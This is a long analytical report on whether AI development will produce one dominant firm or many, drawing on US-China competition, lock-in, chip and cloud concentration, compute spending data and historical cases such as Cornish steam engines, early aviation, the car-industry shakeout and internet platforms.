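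Spending is also a poor guide to strategic importance. Furman concedes that the second-best model may not work for cybersecurity and military espionage, where a system's value depends on how it compares with the rival's. These uses might account for a few per cent of spending but most of what worries governments. Lawfare quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that military AI will be a race and "speed wins". Furman thinks the argument that America can't slow down because of China is partly sincere and partly an excuse for companies and politicians who don't want to slow down anyway.

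### Countries gain from using AI

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain from a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, mainly by spreading it through the whole economy over decades. The country that dominates the newest industry may not gain the most. Ding emphasizes the supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to local work. A country with a few brilliant laboratories but too few of these engineers may gain less than its inventions suggest.

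Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Developers can release a better model within months, but it can still take years to change how a hospital operates.

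Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, turn this idea into advice for the American government. They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the race to AGI but less secure in the races to use AI in defence, spread it through the economy and supply it to other countries. They also describe a race to the bottom on safety, which both sides should avoid. They quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who defined winning as having 80 per cent of the world use American technology. By that definition the prize is market share, which a country could win with cheaper models that are not the best. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says Chinese models have this kind of advantage because they cost less to run and let customers keep control of their data.

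Kahl's claim that each country could lead in different domains is well supported. He estimates that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. But China leads in factory robots, with more than five times as many in operation as the United States in 2024, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

It is harder to say who is ahead in adoption. CSIS compares three surveys that disagree. In one from 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. McKinsey found the two regions about equal in 2025, and Microsoft later found that 26 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15 per cent in China. American companies also use Chinese models, such as the Alibaba model Airbnb uses for customer service. This supports Ding's view that a country can benefit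 from a technology it did not invent, but it also makes adoption an awkward measure of which country is ahead.

### Lock-in through agents and company data

Easy switching may last only through the industry's early years. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to try to end it by selling products built on top of their models. Business software companies kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades this way. The products include coding tools, assistants connected to a company's records, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that had worked with every team in a company would know much that nobody had written down. If the company couldn't transfer that knowledge to another supplier's agent, it would have "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired".

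Suppose a company pays 100 a year for such an agent, and replacing it would cost 60 in disruption and retraining. A rival with an equally good agent would have to charge 80 a year or less for the company to recover the cost of switching within three years. The existing supplier can therefore charge far more than the Bertrand argument implies.

Developers may also gain power over the software companies that build on their models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes Anthropic's move into legal and financial software, where some of its customers do business. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* warns that a developer could cut off such customers at will and supports rules requiring developers to treat them neutrally.

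Lock-in can produce several winners, because different customers can be tied to different suppliers. If four suppliers each had agents in a quarter of large companies, each would have a substantial prize. Narayanan and Kapur expect Microsoft and Google to be strong competitors because they already have so many business customers. They also expect companies to resist buying digital workers, for fear of becoming dependent on them. Early figures are consistent with a small group of winners. The combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in consumer use rose from about 85 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026, according to Fideres' *The AI boom is following a familiar script*.

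But lock-in would make being early much more valuable. At present, a developer that falls behind for six months can win its customers back with a better model. If those customers had spent the six months training a rival's agents, a better model might not be enough to win them back.

### Control of chips and cloud services

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, thinks the danger lies in inputs like these. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he calls competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" but worries that monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze them.

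*Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) argues that much of the competition is only apparent. Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which then spend money on the investors' cloud services. This ties the developers to companies they might otherwise have displaced. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals if the boom collapses.

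Goldstein and Salib answer that the large investors do not own OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI are in conflict as often as they cooperate. They also point to new competition in chips from Google, AMD and Intel, which are challenging Nvidia. They don't claim to know whether those challenges will succeed.

A chip monopoly would be a very large prize, but it would not go to whoever trained the best model first. A chip maker usually gains from having many customers, so it has some reason to keep several developers in business. Competition between developers would be in more danger if a company that controlled scarce compute also owned one developer and withheld compute from the others.

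### If AI takes over AI research

Most of the evidence for many winners comes from a period when people did most of the research. Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden leap through self-improving AI "highly implausible", and add that many policymakers and investors aren't comfortable betting on one. That discomfort is a good reason to plan for ordinary competition, but not evidence that the leap won't happen.

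In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, Rajan says he thinks the first company with a fully self-improving model might get a month or two of advantage, with its capabilities growing exponentially. Rivals would then follow, perhaps overtaking it with new techniques, as leading developers have repeatedly done to one another. Companies could also hire one another's staff. Rajan finds permanent dominance implausible unless the leader disabled or destroyed its competitors.

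The argument for a decisive prize concerns that exception. In Bostrom's example of a one-year transition, a project two months ahead would reach strong superintelligence when its rival was only a month past the crossover. The rival would get there two months later if the leader left it alone. Rajan's reply therefore rebuts the idea that a short lead lasts by itself, but not the idea that the leader could use those two months to stop everyone else.

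Some of the ways rivals now catch up might also stop working. As Bostrom argued, rivals would learn less by hiring if AI systems did the research, and customers cannot switch to a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Followers would still have some advantages, since they could automate their own research. If large performance gains still required enormous increases in compute, even a company with millions of automated researchers might soon run short of chips.

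Slow adoption answers some parts of the argument for a decisive prize better than others. A developer can put a better AI researcher to work in its own laboratory almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. An army still has to go through procurement, which Kahl and Mitre describe as slow in the United States. Ding's arguments, and those of Narayanan and Kapoor, therefore give little reason to think that a leader's research would stay slow, but good reason to doubt that it could quickly turn better research into military power.

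## How competition worked in steam, aircraft, cars and internet platforms

Some earlier technologies rewarded many firms, at least for a while, but others began with hundreds of firms and ended with a handful. People who expect AI to have many winners often compare it with electricity or the internet, and assume the first outcome was typical. In the four cases below, the inventors often did not go on to produce the technology, and fewer still made much money from it.

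### Steam engines in Cornwall

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, flooded easily, and their owners pumped them out with steam engines. Coal had to come from Wales by sea, so it was expensive. Engineers judged an engine by its duty, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal.

The early engines followed a design that Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712, and after decades of refinement the best had a duty of a little under 10 million. James Watt patented a far more efficient engine in 1769. Parliament extended the patent to 1800, and Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. As Nuvolari (2001) describes in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, mine owners came to find these payments oppressive, and Boulton and Watt refused to license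 engineers who wanted to improve the design. Some mines installed engines that infringed the patent. The courts upheld the patent in 1799, and when it expired a year later, the Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt.

For the next decade the mines enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers appointed one of their own, Joel Lean, to publish a monthly report on the county's working engines. The report gave each engine's duty and described its design and how its engineer ran it. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a new type of engine that used high-pressure steam. He did not patent it, so anyone could copy it.

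The figures for 1793 and 1798 come from William Pole's *The Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) and the later ones from Lean's reports. Duty is in millions.

| Year | Engines in the average | Average duty | Best engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1793 | 17 | 19.6 | not given |
| 1798 | 21 | 15.8 | 27.5 |
| 1813 | 29 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| 1820 | 46 | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 1830 | 56 | 43.3 | 78.0 |
| 1838 | 61 | 48.7 | 84.2 |

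The average Cornish engine in 1838 needed about 60 per cent less coal than in 1813 to pump the same water. Watt had inspected the best engine of the 1790s and pronounced it perfect, and many engineers elsewhere in Britain refused to believe the later figures. In 1838 one of them, G. H. Palmer, calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could raise more than 44 million pounds of water by one foot per bushel of coal, which was less than the Cornish average that year. The theory was wrong, and *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) treats Lean's reports, which published the Cornish figures, as a good source.

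Allen (1983) named this kind of progress in *Collective invention*. In collective invention, rival firms freely tell one another how their new equipment is built and how well it works, and each improves on what the others have done. Allen found it among the ironmakers of Cleveland, in northern England, who shared details of their blast furnaces between 1850 and 1875.

### Why the Cornish mines shared

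Sharing information about engines suited the Cornish mines for three reasons. No theory could predict how a change to the boiler or the valves would affect the whole engine, so engineers learned most by comparing many engines. Investors usually owned shares in several mines, so they cared more about the district than about any one mine. Mines also hired engineers one job at a time, and a good figure in Lean's report helped an engineer get the next job.

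Inventors who asked for royalties did badly. Arthur Woolf, a Cornish engineer, patented an engine in 1804 and later offered it to the mines on terms like Watt's, but most waited for the patent to expire in 1818. When he invented a better valve in 1823, he didn't patent it. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari calculates that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent between 1813 and 1852, although its engineers led the field for much of that time.

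It is harder to say how much of the improvement the reports caused. Average duty was no higher in 1813 than in 1793, although Watt's patent had expired 13 years earlier, so the end of his monopoly was clearly not enough by itself. But Trevithick's engine appeared at about the same time as the reports, and high-pressure steam would have saved coal even if nobody had published anything. The record of one Boulton and Watt engine at the Stray Park mine helps a little, because its duty doubled from 16 million to 32 million within about three years of Lean's first report on it.

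Historians also disagree about whether Watt's patent held steam power back. Nuvolari thinks it did serious harm. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, blame the delay on other things, including a widespread belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, found new archival evidence that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. The patent may also have helped pay for the original invention. Watt's engine, which came from a firm with a monopoly, had nearly three times the duty of the best Newcomen engine. Four decades later, the best Cornish engines, developed by engineers who mostly gave their work away, had about three times the duty of Watt's.

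Bessen and Nuvolari argue that sharing of this kind has been far from exceptional since the nineteenth century. But it doesn't happen everywhere. People proposed similar reports for the engines in Britain's textile districts, but the proposals failed. An association of steam users founded in Manchester in 1855, partly on Lean's model, attracted only a small portion of them.

### Aircraft before and after 1908

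The aeroplane also began with people who shared their work. Meyer (2013), in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*, describes decades in which experimenters in many countries published their results, wrote to one another and copied earlier designs. They took out hundreds of patents before 1900 but treated them much like publications. Two important inventors, Lawrence Hargrave and Alberto Santos-Dumont, refused on principle to patent their aeronautical work. Few of the experimenters seem to have thought of starting a business, because they wanted to fly and to get credit for helping.

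The Wright brothers learned from this community and then left it. In 1903, the year of their first powered flight, they applied for an American patent on their method of controlling an aircraft, and they received it in 1906. Octave Chanute, an engineer whose work they had used, criticised them for learning from others and then refusing to share, according to WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation*.

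Public flights soon convinced others that aircraft could be profitable. Meyer's *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (2025), a preliminary study of about 14,000 patents, found that yearly applications more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910. New manufacturers appeared across the industrialised countries in 1908, working largely from public information. Companies owned about 5 per cent of aeronautical patents in the 1880s and still only about 10 per cent by 1914. Their share reached about 25 per cent during the First World War, because military orders had created large manufacturers that did their own research.

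In the United States the Wrights sued their rivals, above all the manufacturer Glenn Curtiss, and won. In 1917, with the country about to enter the war, the government pressed manufacturers to pool their patents so that all members could use them. The holder of the Wright patent had asked for a royalty of 5 per cent, and the government offered 1.25 per cent, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. The final rate was 1 per cent. The pool lasted until 1975.

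The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers* (2015), sees little solid evidence for the usual claim that the lawsuits crippled American aviation until the government stepped in. America had certainly fallen behind, and Crouch notes that its airmen went into combat in European designs, apart from some naval crews in Curtiss flying boats. Katznelson and Howells (2015) go further in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* and argue that officials invented the problem to get patents cheaply. Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014) points out that the Wrights never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after they had beaten him in court.

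The same article suggests that the pool itself may have depressed innovation, because patenting declined afterwards and sales hardly grew for a decade. This is weak evidence. Meyer shows that patenting was already falling during the war, partly because inventors did not want the enemy to read their patents, even though spending on research rose. The end of the war also removed most of the demand for aircraft.

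Making the first flight gave the United States little advantage over other countries. Fourteen years later, it was buying its fighters from Europe. It eventually caught up, and the American company Boeing now shares almost the whole market for large passenger jets with Europe's Airbus. Enthusiasts with workshops could once compete, but developing a new airliner now costs billions of dollars, which leaves room for only two firms.

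### Cars and the shakeout

Starting a car company was cheap in 1900. Machine shops sold engines and carriage makers sold bodies, often on credit, so a new firm could just assemble the parts. Henry Ford's company started in 1903 with $28,000 in cash. More than 700 firms eventually entered the American industry. The economist Steven Klepper traced their histories and found that the number in business peaked at about 270 in 1909 and had fallen to nine by 1941. Three of the nine (General Motors, Ford and Chrysler) made more than four-fifths of the cars.

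Economists call a collapse like this a shakeout. This one happened even as sales boomed. American factories made roughly 120,000 cars in 1909 and more than 3.5 million in 1941, and average output per firm rose from about 450 cars a year to about 400,000.

Patents had little to do with the fall in the number of car firms. George Selden, a lawyer, held a patent that supposedly covered all petrol cars, and an association of manufacturers collected royalties on it. Ford refused to pay and won on appeal in 1911. A few years later most of the industry agreed to share patents, and the number of firms kept falling.

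Klepper's explanation is that research is worth more to a large firm. Suppose a project costs $1 million and finds a way to make each car $10 cheaper. A firm that makes 200,000 cars a year saves $2 million in the first year. A firm that makes 5,000 cars a year saves $50,000 and would need 20 years to recover the cost, so it doesn't try. The large firm can now cut its price by $5 and still earn more on each car than before, while the small firm has to match the price without having cut its costs. The large firm gains customers, so its next project is worth even more. Eventually the price falls so low that newcomers, who have to start small, can't make a profit, and firms leave without anyone replacing them.

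Ford cut the price of the Model T from about $850 in 1908 to less than $300 by the mid-1920s, largely by repeatedly redesigning its factory. Rivals could buy a Model T and take it apart, but they still lacked the factory that let Ford build it so cheaply.

Klepper found that the number of carmakers fell over three decades, with no single event to set off the decline. This fits less well with other economists' view that shakeouts start when one design becomes standard and the firms that bet on other designs fail. He also found that firms that had entered early kept outliving later ones long after the basic design had settled. But the first American company to make petrol cars for sale, which the Duryea brothers set up in the 1890s, soon disappeared. Ford's third company made about half of America's cars in the early 1920s, then lost the lead to General Motors, which offered more variety and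 sold cars on credit.

Klepper's argument depends on the large firm keeping its improvement to itself for a while. If every rival could copy the $10 saving immediately, the small firm would get it for free. In Cornwall, a mine with a single engine could learn from the 60 others in Lean's report, so it did not need to be large.

### Search engines and social networks

Internet companies were even cheaper to start than car companies, but their markets became more concentrated. In search, Lycos, Yahoo and AltaVista were well known before Google existed. Google's founders, then graduate students at Stanford, published a paper in 1998 explaining how they ranked a page by the links pointing to it. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that it handled about 90 per cent of American searches in 2020, while Microsoft's Bing, in second place,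 handled about 6 per cent.

Size helps a search engine less directly, since people don't choose one because their friends use it. Search companies use clicks to improve their results, and a company with more users sees more of the rare queries that are hardest to answer. Google could also afford to be the default search engine on most phones and browsers, for which it paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion in 2021. A rival with a twentieth of the searches would earn much less from the same position, so it could not sensibly bid as much. Klepper's point about large firms and research therefore applies to distribution too.

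Social networks are a clear example of a product that improves as more people join, yet the early leaders lost. Friendster opened to the public in 2003, and MySpace soon overtook it. The media company News Corp bought MySpace in 2005 as part of a $580 million deal. Facebook, which began at Harvard in 2004, passed MySpace within about five years, and News Corp sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011.

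Facebook could catch up because the size of a network matters less to each user than how many of their friends are on it. If 20 of a student's friends use a network with 50 million members and 80 use one with 5,000, the smaller network is better for that student. Facebook spread from one university to the next, so it was the largest network at each university long before it was the largest overall.

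Once Facebook was the largest social network nearly everywhere, newcomers could no longer use this route. Facebook also bought two of the most promising newcomers, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. TikTok, the challenger that did break through, shows people videos by strangers, so a new user needs no friends there. In 2025 another federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the government's claim that Facebook's owner, Meta, had a monopoly, largely because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube.

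### What separated the outcomes

The cases differ in what one experiment cost, how easily rivals could copy the result, and whether customers gained by joining the largest firm.

| | Cost of one experiment | Ease of copying | Benefit to users of joining the largest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornish engines | Small changes to engines the mines needed anyway | Easy, through monthly reports | None |
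| Early aircraft | Within reach of enthusiasts | Easy until about 1908, then harder | None |
| Cars | Low at first, then very high | Easy for the car, hard for the factory | Small |
| Search | Low at first, then very high | Easy for the basic idea, hard for the data | Indirect, through better results |
| Social networks | Low at first | Easy for features, hard for the users | Large |

When experiments take little time and money, many people can invent, but that does not keep a market open. A student could build a social network in a few weeks, yet that market became one of the most concentrated of all. Whether a market stays open depends more on how easily rivals can copy what makes a product successful. In Cornwall, rivals needed the design of the steam engine, which Lean published. Ford's rivals needed a factory, and Facebook's rivals needed its users, whom they could not get from published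 information.

The car industry matters most for the argument about AI. Furman points out that chatbots lack Facebook's network effect, but cars had hardly any network effect either, and the industry still shrank from about 270 firms to nine. Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training a model becomes less important as the market grows. That is right if the cost stays fixed, but in cars the cost of keeping up rose along with sales, because a bigger market made it worthwhile for the largest firms to spend more on research and factories. Whether AI developers follow the same path depends on how much experiments cost and how quickly rivals can copy the results. More than one firm can survive a shakeout, though, and the three big American carmakers competed with one another for decades.

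We can't tell from four famous cases how much weight each of these factors deserves. None involved a machine that could do the research by itself, or a technology that gave its owner the power over rivals that people have feared from nuclear weapons.

### Invention, production and profit

"Broadly distributed" describes early invention in these industries well. Dozens of engineers improved the Cornish engine, and contributors to early aviation included dentists, farmers and clergymen as well as engineers. Many small teams built the web's early search engines and social networks. The phrase describes later development less well, since most improvements to cars then came from the large manufacturers.

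In most of these industries, many firms competed in production only for a time. Aircraft and cars each had a crowded first decade or two, followed by a long decline in the number of firms. Search and social networks did the same within about ten years. The Cornish engine was the exception, since no single firm ever took over its design.

Few inventors profited. John Taylor, a leading Cornish mine owner, wrote in 1830 that nobody who had improved steam engines since Boulton and Watt had made any money from it. The savings went to the mines, and to the landowners who took a fixed proportion of the ore. Meyer found that few people who patented aircraft designs seem to have worked in the industry. Most car firms failed. Users often did much better. For example, a Model T cost about a third as much in the mid-1920s as in 1908. Users would gain from cheaper AI in much the same way, even if only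 two or three developers were left to sell it.

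## Whether large pools of compute keep innovation inside a few firms

American carmaking shrank from about 270 firms to nine as the largest firms spent more on research and factories than small firms could match. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to those factories. The biggest developers now use more than a million advanced chips each, and no university or small company has anything similar. If good ideas come from experiments, and experiments need chips, the firms with the most chips may make most of the discoveries.

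### How compute could turn into discoveries

As with the Cornish engines, no theory reliably predicts how one change will affect the whole system, so AI researchers usually have to train one model with a new method and one without it, then compare them. A company with more compute can make more of these comparisons in the same time.

Small tests are cheap, but their results can be misleading because a method's benefit can shrink or grow as models get larger. A developer therefore repeats its most promising tests at larger sizes before the final training run, which produces the model it releases. A company that can't afford the larger tests has to guess which methods will work in the final run.

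Compute also affects what a successful method is worth. A firm with a large pool can apply the method to a larger model, wherever the idea came from. If a university publishes a discovery, the firm may use it to build a better product.

Suppose firm A has 1,000 units of research compute a year and firm B has 100. Each uses a tenth on its final run and the rest on experiments. Testing an idea takes 3 units, and one idea in 30 works. The last column shows what B could do if it learned all of A's methods without using any compute and stopped experimenting.

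| | Firm A | Firm B, no copying | Firm B, full copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on experiments | 900 | 90 | 0 |
| Ideas tested | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| Working methods | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Spent on the final run | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Without copying, B has one method where A has ten, and its final run is a tenth the size of A's. With full copying, B matches A using a tenth of the compute. Real copying is slower and less complete, so B would still arrive later, but a follower saves more by copying when the leader has spent more on finding out what works.

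The example probably also overstates A's advantage. Researchers test their best ideas first, so ten times as many tests should produce fewer than ten times as many discoveries. But the example assumes that a small test is enough to show whether a method works. If that took a test that needed 100 units, A could run nine a year and B couldn't run any.

### How developers divide their compute

A's habit of spending nine-tenths of its research compute on things other than the final run comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on compute in 2024:

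| Use | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | 4.5 | 66% |
| Final training runs of released models | 0.5 | 7% |
| Serving customers | 1.8 | 26% |

The largest category includes tests at various sizes, the production of artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include forecasts for the last months of the year. The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, one of the main models of the period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These assumptions give a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion.

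Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), published their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute, but only about 15 times as much on final runs.

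This is roughly what one would expect if followers save on experiments by learning from leaders. MiniMax may have learned quite directly. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one family of video models and falls to about 12 per cent without them. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

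Revenue from a popular product can pay for chips, but serving its users also ties chips up. By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its research spending still rose, to $9 billion by Epoch AI's projection. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. A developer can't always move chips from one use to the other. Epoch AI notes that when Amazon or Microsoft runs a developer's model for its own cloud customers, the developer may have no control over those chips. A company's total compute therefore overstates what its researchers can use.

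The totals are still very large. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025, measured in the number of H100 chips that would do the same work, were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

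The largest of these five pools was only about three times the size of the smallest, but the gap between the five and most other developers is far wider. At its planned rate for 2026, OpenAI would spend about as much on compute in a day as MiniMax spends on research compute in a year, though OpenAI's figure includes serving customers.

### Do better methods need bigger models?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether new methods help models of every size equally. If they did, a small laboratory would gain as much from progress as a large one. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that methods for training language models improved so much between 2012 and 2023 that a developer in 2023 could match an old model with about one 22,000th of the compute the old methods would have needed.

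Gundlach and colleagues first looked for these savings in small models. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly duplicated one another. This is another reason firm A's ten methods would not be worth ten times as much as firm B's one. Even with generous allowances for methods they did not test, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

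They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute.

| Comparison with the LSTM | Compute saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer, easy accuracy target | 7.9 times | Measured |
| Modern Transformer, harder target | 29 times | Measured |
| Modern Transformer, typical 2017 budget | About 77 times | Extrapolated |
| Early Transformer, typical 2023 budget | 352 times | Extrapolated |

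Another improvement also depended on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on making their models larger. Two years later, DeepMind showed that developers should increase training data at the same rate as model size. The two methods give similar results for small models, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that DeepMind's reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

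Together, better methods can account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times by 2023, or nearly 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings come from the Transformer and DeepMind's recipe. For a developer with a very small budget, the total gain was perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that ordinary improvements in chips would provide in a decade. The researchers conclude that better methods have helped developers with a lot of compute much more than those with little.

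The measured part of this result is fairly convincing, but the largest numbers are extrapolations. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The 2023 figure extends the trend to about a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the calculation. Developers have also spent years learning how best to scale up Transformers and very little time on the older LSTMs, which might do better with equal attention. The study stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on training data, so it leaves out most of the progress in reinforcement learning, which developers have since relied on heavily.

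Gundlach and colleagues also warn that methods whose benefits grow with scale may be hard to recognise in small tests. A method could even improve large models while making small ones worse, in which case only a company with a lot of compute would discover it. This is possible, but their main example, the Transformer, doesn't show it. The modern Transformer was already about eight times more efficient than the LSTM at the smallest scale they report. The Google researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. A small laboratory could have invented it and seen that it was an improvement, though only a large one could have found out the size of that improvement.

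### Fixed costs and the price of entry

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, start from the same economies of scale as the natural-monopoly argument and add a smaller fixed cost for adapting a model to each use. They also find economies of scope, because the same model can edit an essay, find errors in computer code and plan a holiday. A rival that sells only a holiday planner has to recover all its training costs from that one product.

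Newcomers also have to obtain compute, data and skilled staff. Spending on compute for leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Large technology companies own much of the world's emails, videos and search records, and other owners of data have become less willing to share. In one study that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79 per cent of American news sites blocked the software that OpenAI uses to collect text. Developers short of data can produce artificial training data instead, but this takes more compute.

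Compute also helps firms attract researchers. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer employers who can give them enough chips to work on the best models, and that they enjoy working with other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away. The share of new AI PhD graduates who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022, which left fewer to teach the next generation.

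How many developers survive depends on the size of the market as well as on these barriers. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising development costs reduce the number of firms a market of a given size can support, but that the market is also growing. Suppose customers provide 100 a year towards development costs and staying at the frontier costs each firm 10 a year, so the market can support ten firms. If the cost triples every year and the money from customers doubles, there is room for six firms after one year, four after two and two after three. If the money from customers grew faster than the cost, the number of firms could rise.

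Anthropic's recent accounts fit the more hopeful case. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. But Anthropic may have taken some of that revenue from rivals, and its future bills are much larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If growth slowed, such commitments could cause the kind of shakeout that Korinek and Vipra fear.

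So far, the forces Korinek and Vipra describe have not produced a monopoly. In the first version of their paper, in September 2023, they described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that users rated above the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra now described the market as fiercely competitive. However, many more firms can pass a fixed standard than can stay at the frontier, and a developer that matches GPT-4 today is far behind the leaders.

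### Many developers, few suppliers

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, they square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

- Four firms with 25 per cent each: 4 × 25² = 2,500
- One firm with 70 per cent and three with 10 per cent each: 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200

The index reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. The market in the second line is therefore about as concentrated as one with two equal-sized firms. American authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

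Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected this index for each stage of the AI supply chain, from models back to minerals. The table adds the number of equal-sized firms or countries that would give the same index value.

| Market | Index | Equal competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models released in 2025, by developer | About 490 | 20 |
| Use of leading models, July 2026 | About 1,150 | 9 |
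| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Leading models released in early 2026, by country | About 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | About 10,000 | 1 |

The figures for models make the market look more open than it is. The developer index counts every model equally, so a minor release counts as much as a rival's best product. The figure for use comes from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' models. Its customers are presumably more willing than most to switch models, and about two-thirds of their use went to Chinese models. By contrast, Fideres found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had 91 per cent of consumer use in 2026. Even if those three had equal shares, the index would be about 2,760, well above the American threshold.

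The country figure needs similar care, because only 23 models had come out in 2026 when Akimitsu calculated it. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the leading models and American ones 41 per cent, which gives an index of about 4,000. By either figure, leading models come overwhelmingly from two countries, though developers within each country still compete.

Spillovers explain much of the difference between models and the equipment behind them. Anyone can download an open model, but a chip factory is much harder to copy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. Rivals would need years of practice to catch up, even if they had the designs.

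One company supplies about 86 per cent of AI chips. Such a supplier has reason to sell to several developers, so its dominance doesn't put all AI research inside one firm. But it does make every developer vulnerable to the same shortage. When chips are scarce, suppliers and governments can influence which developers grow.

### Ideas from outside the largest firms

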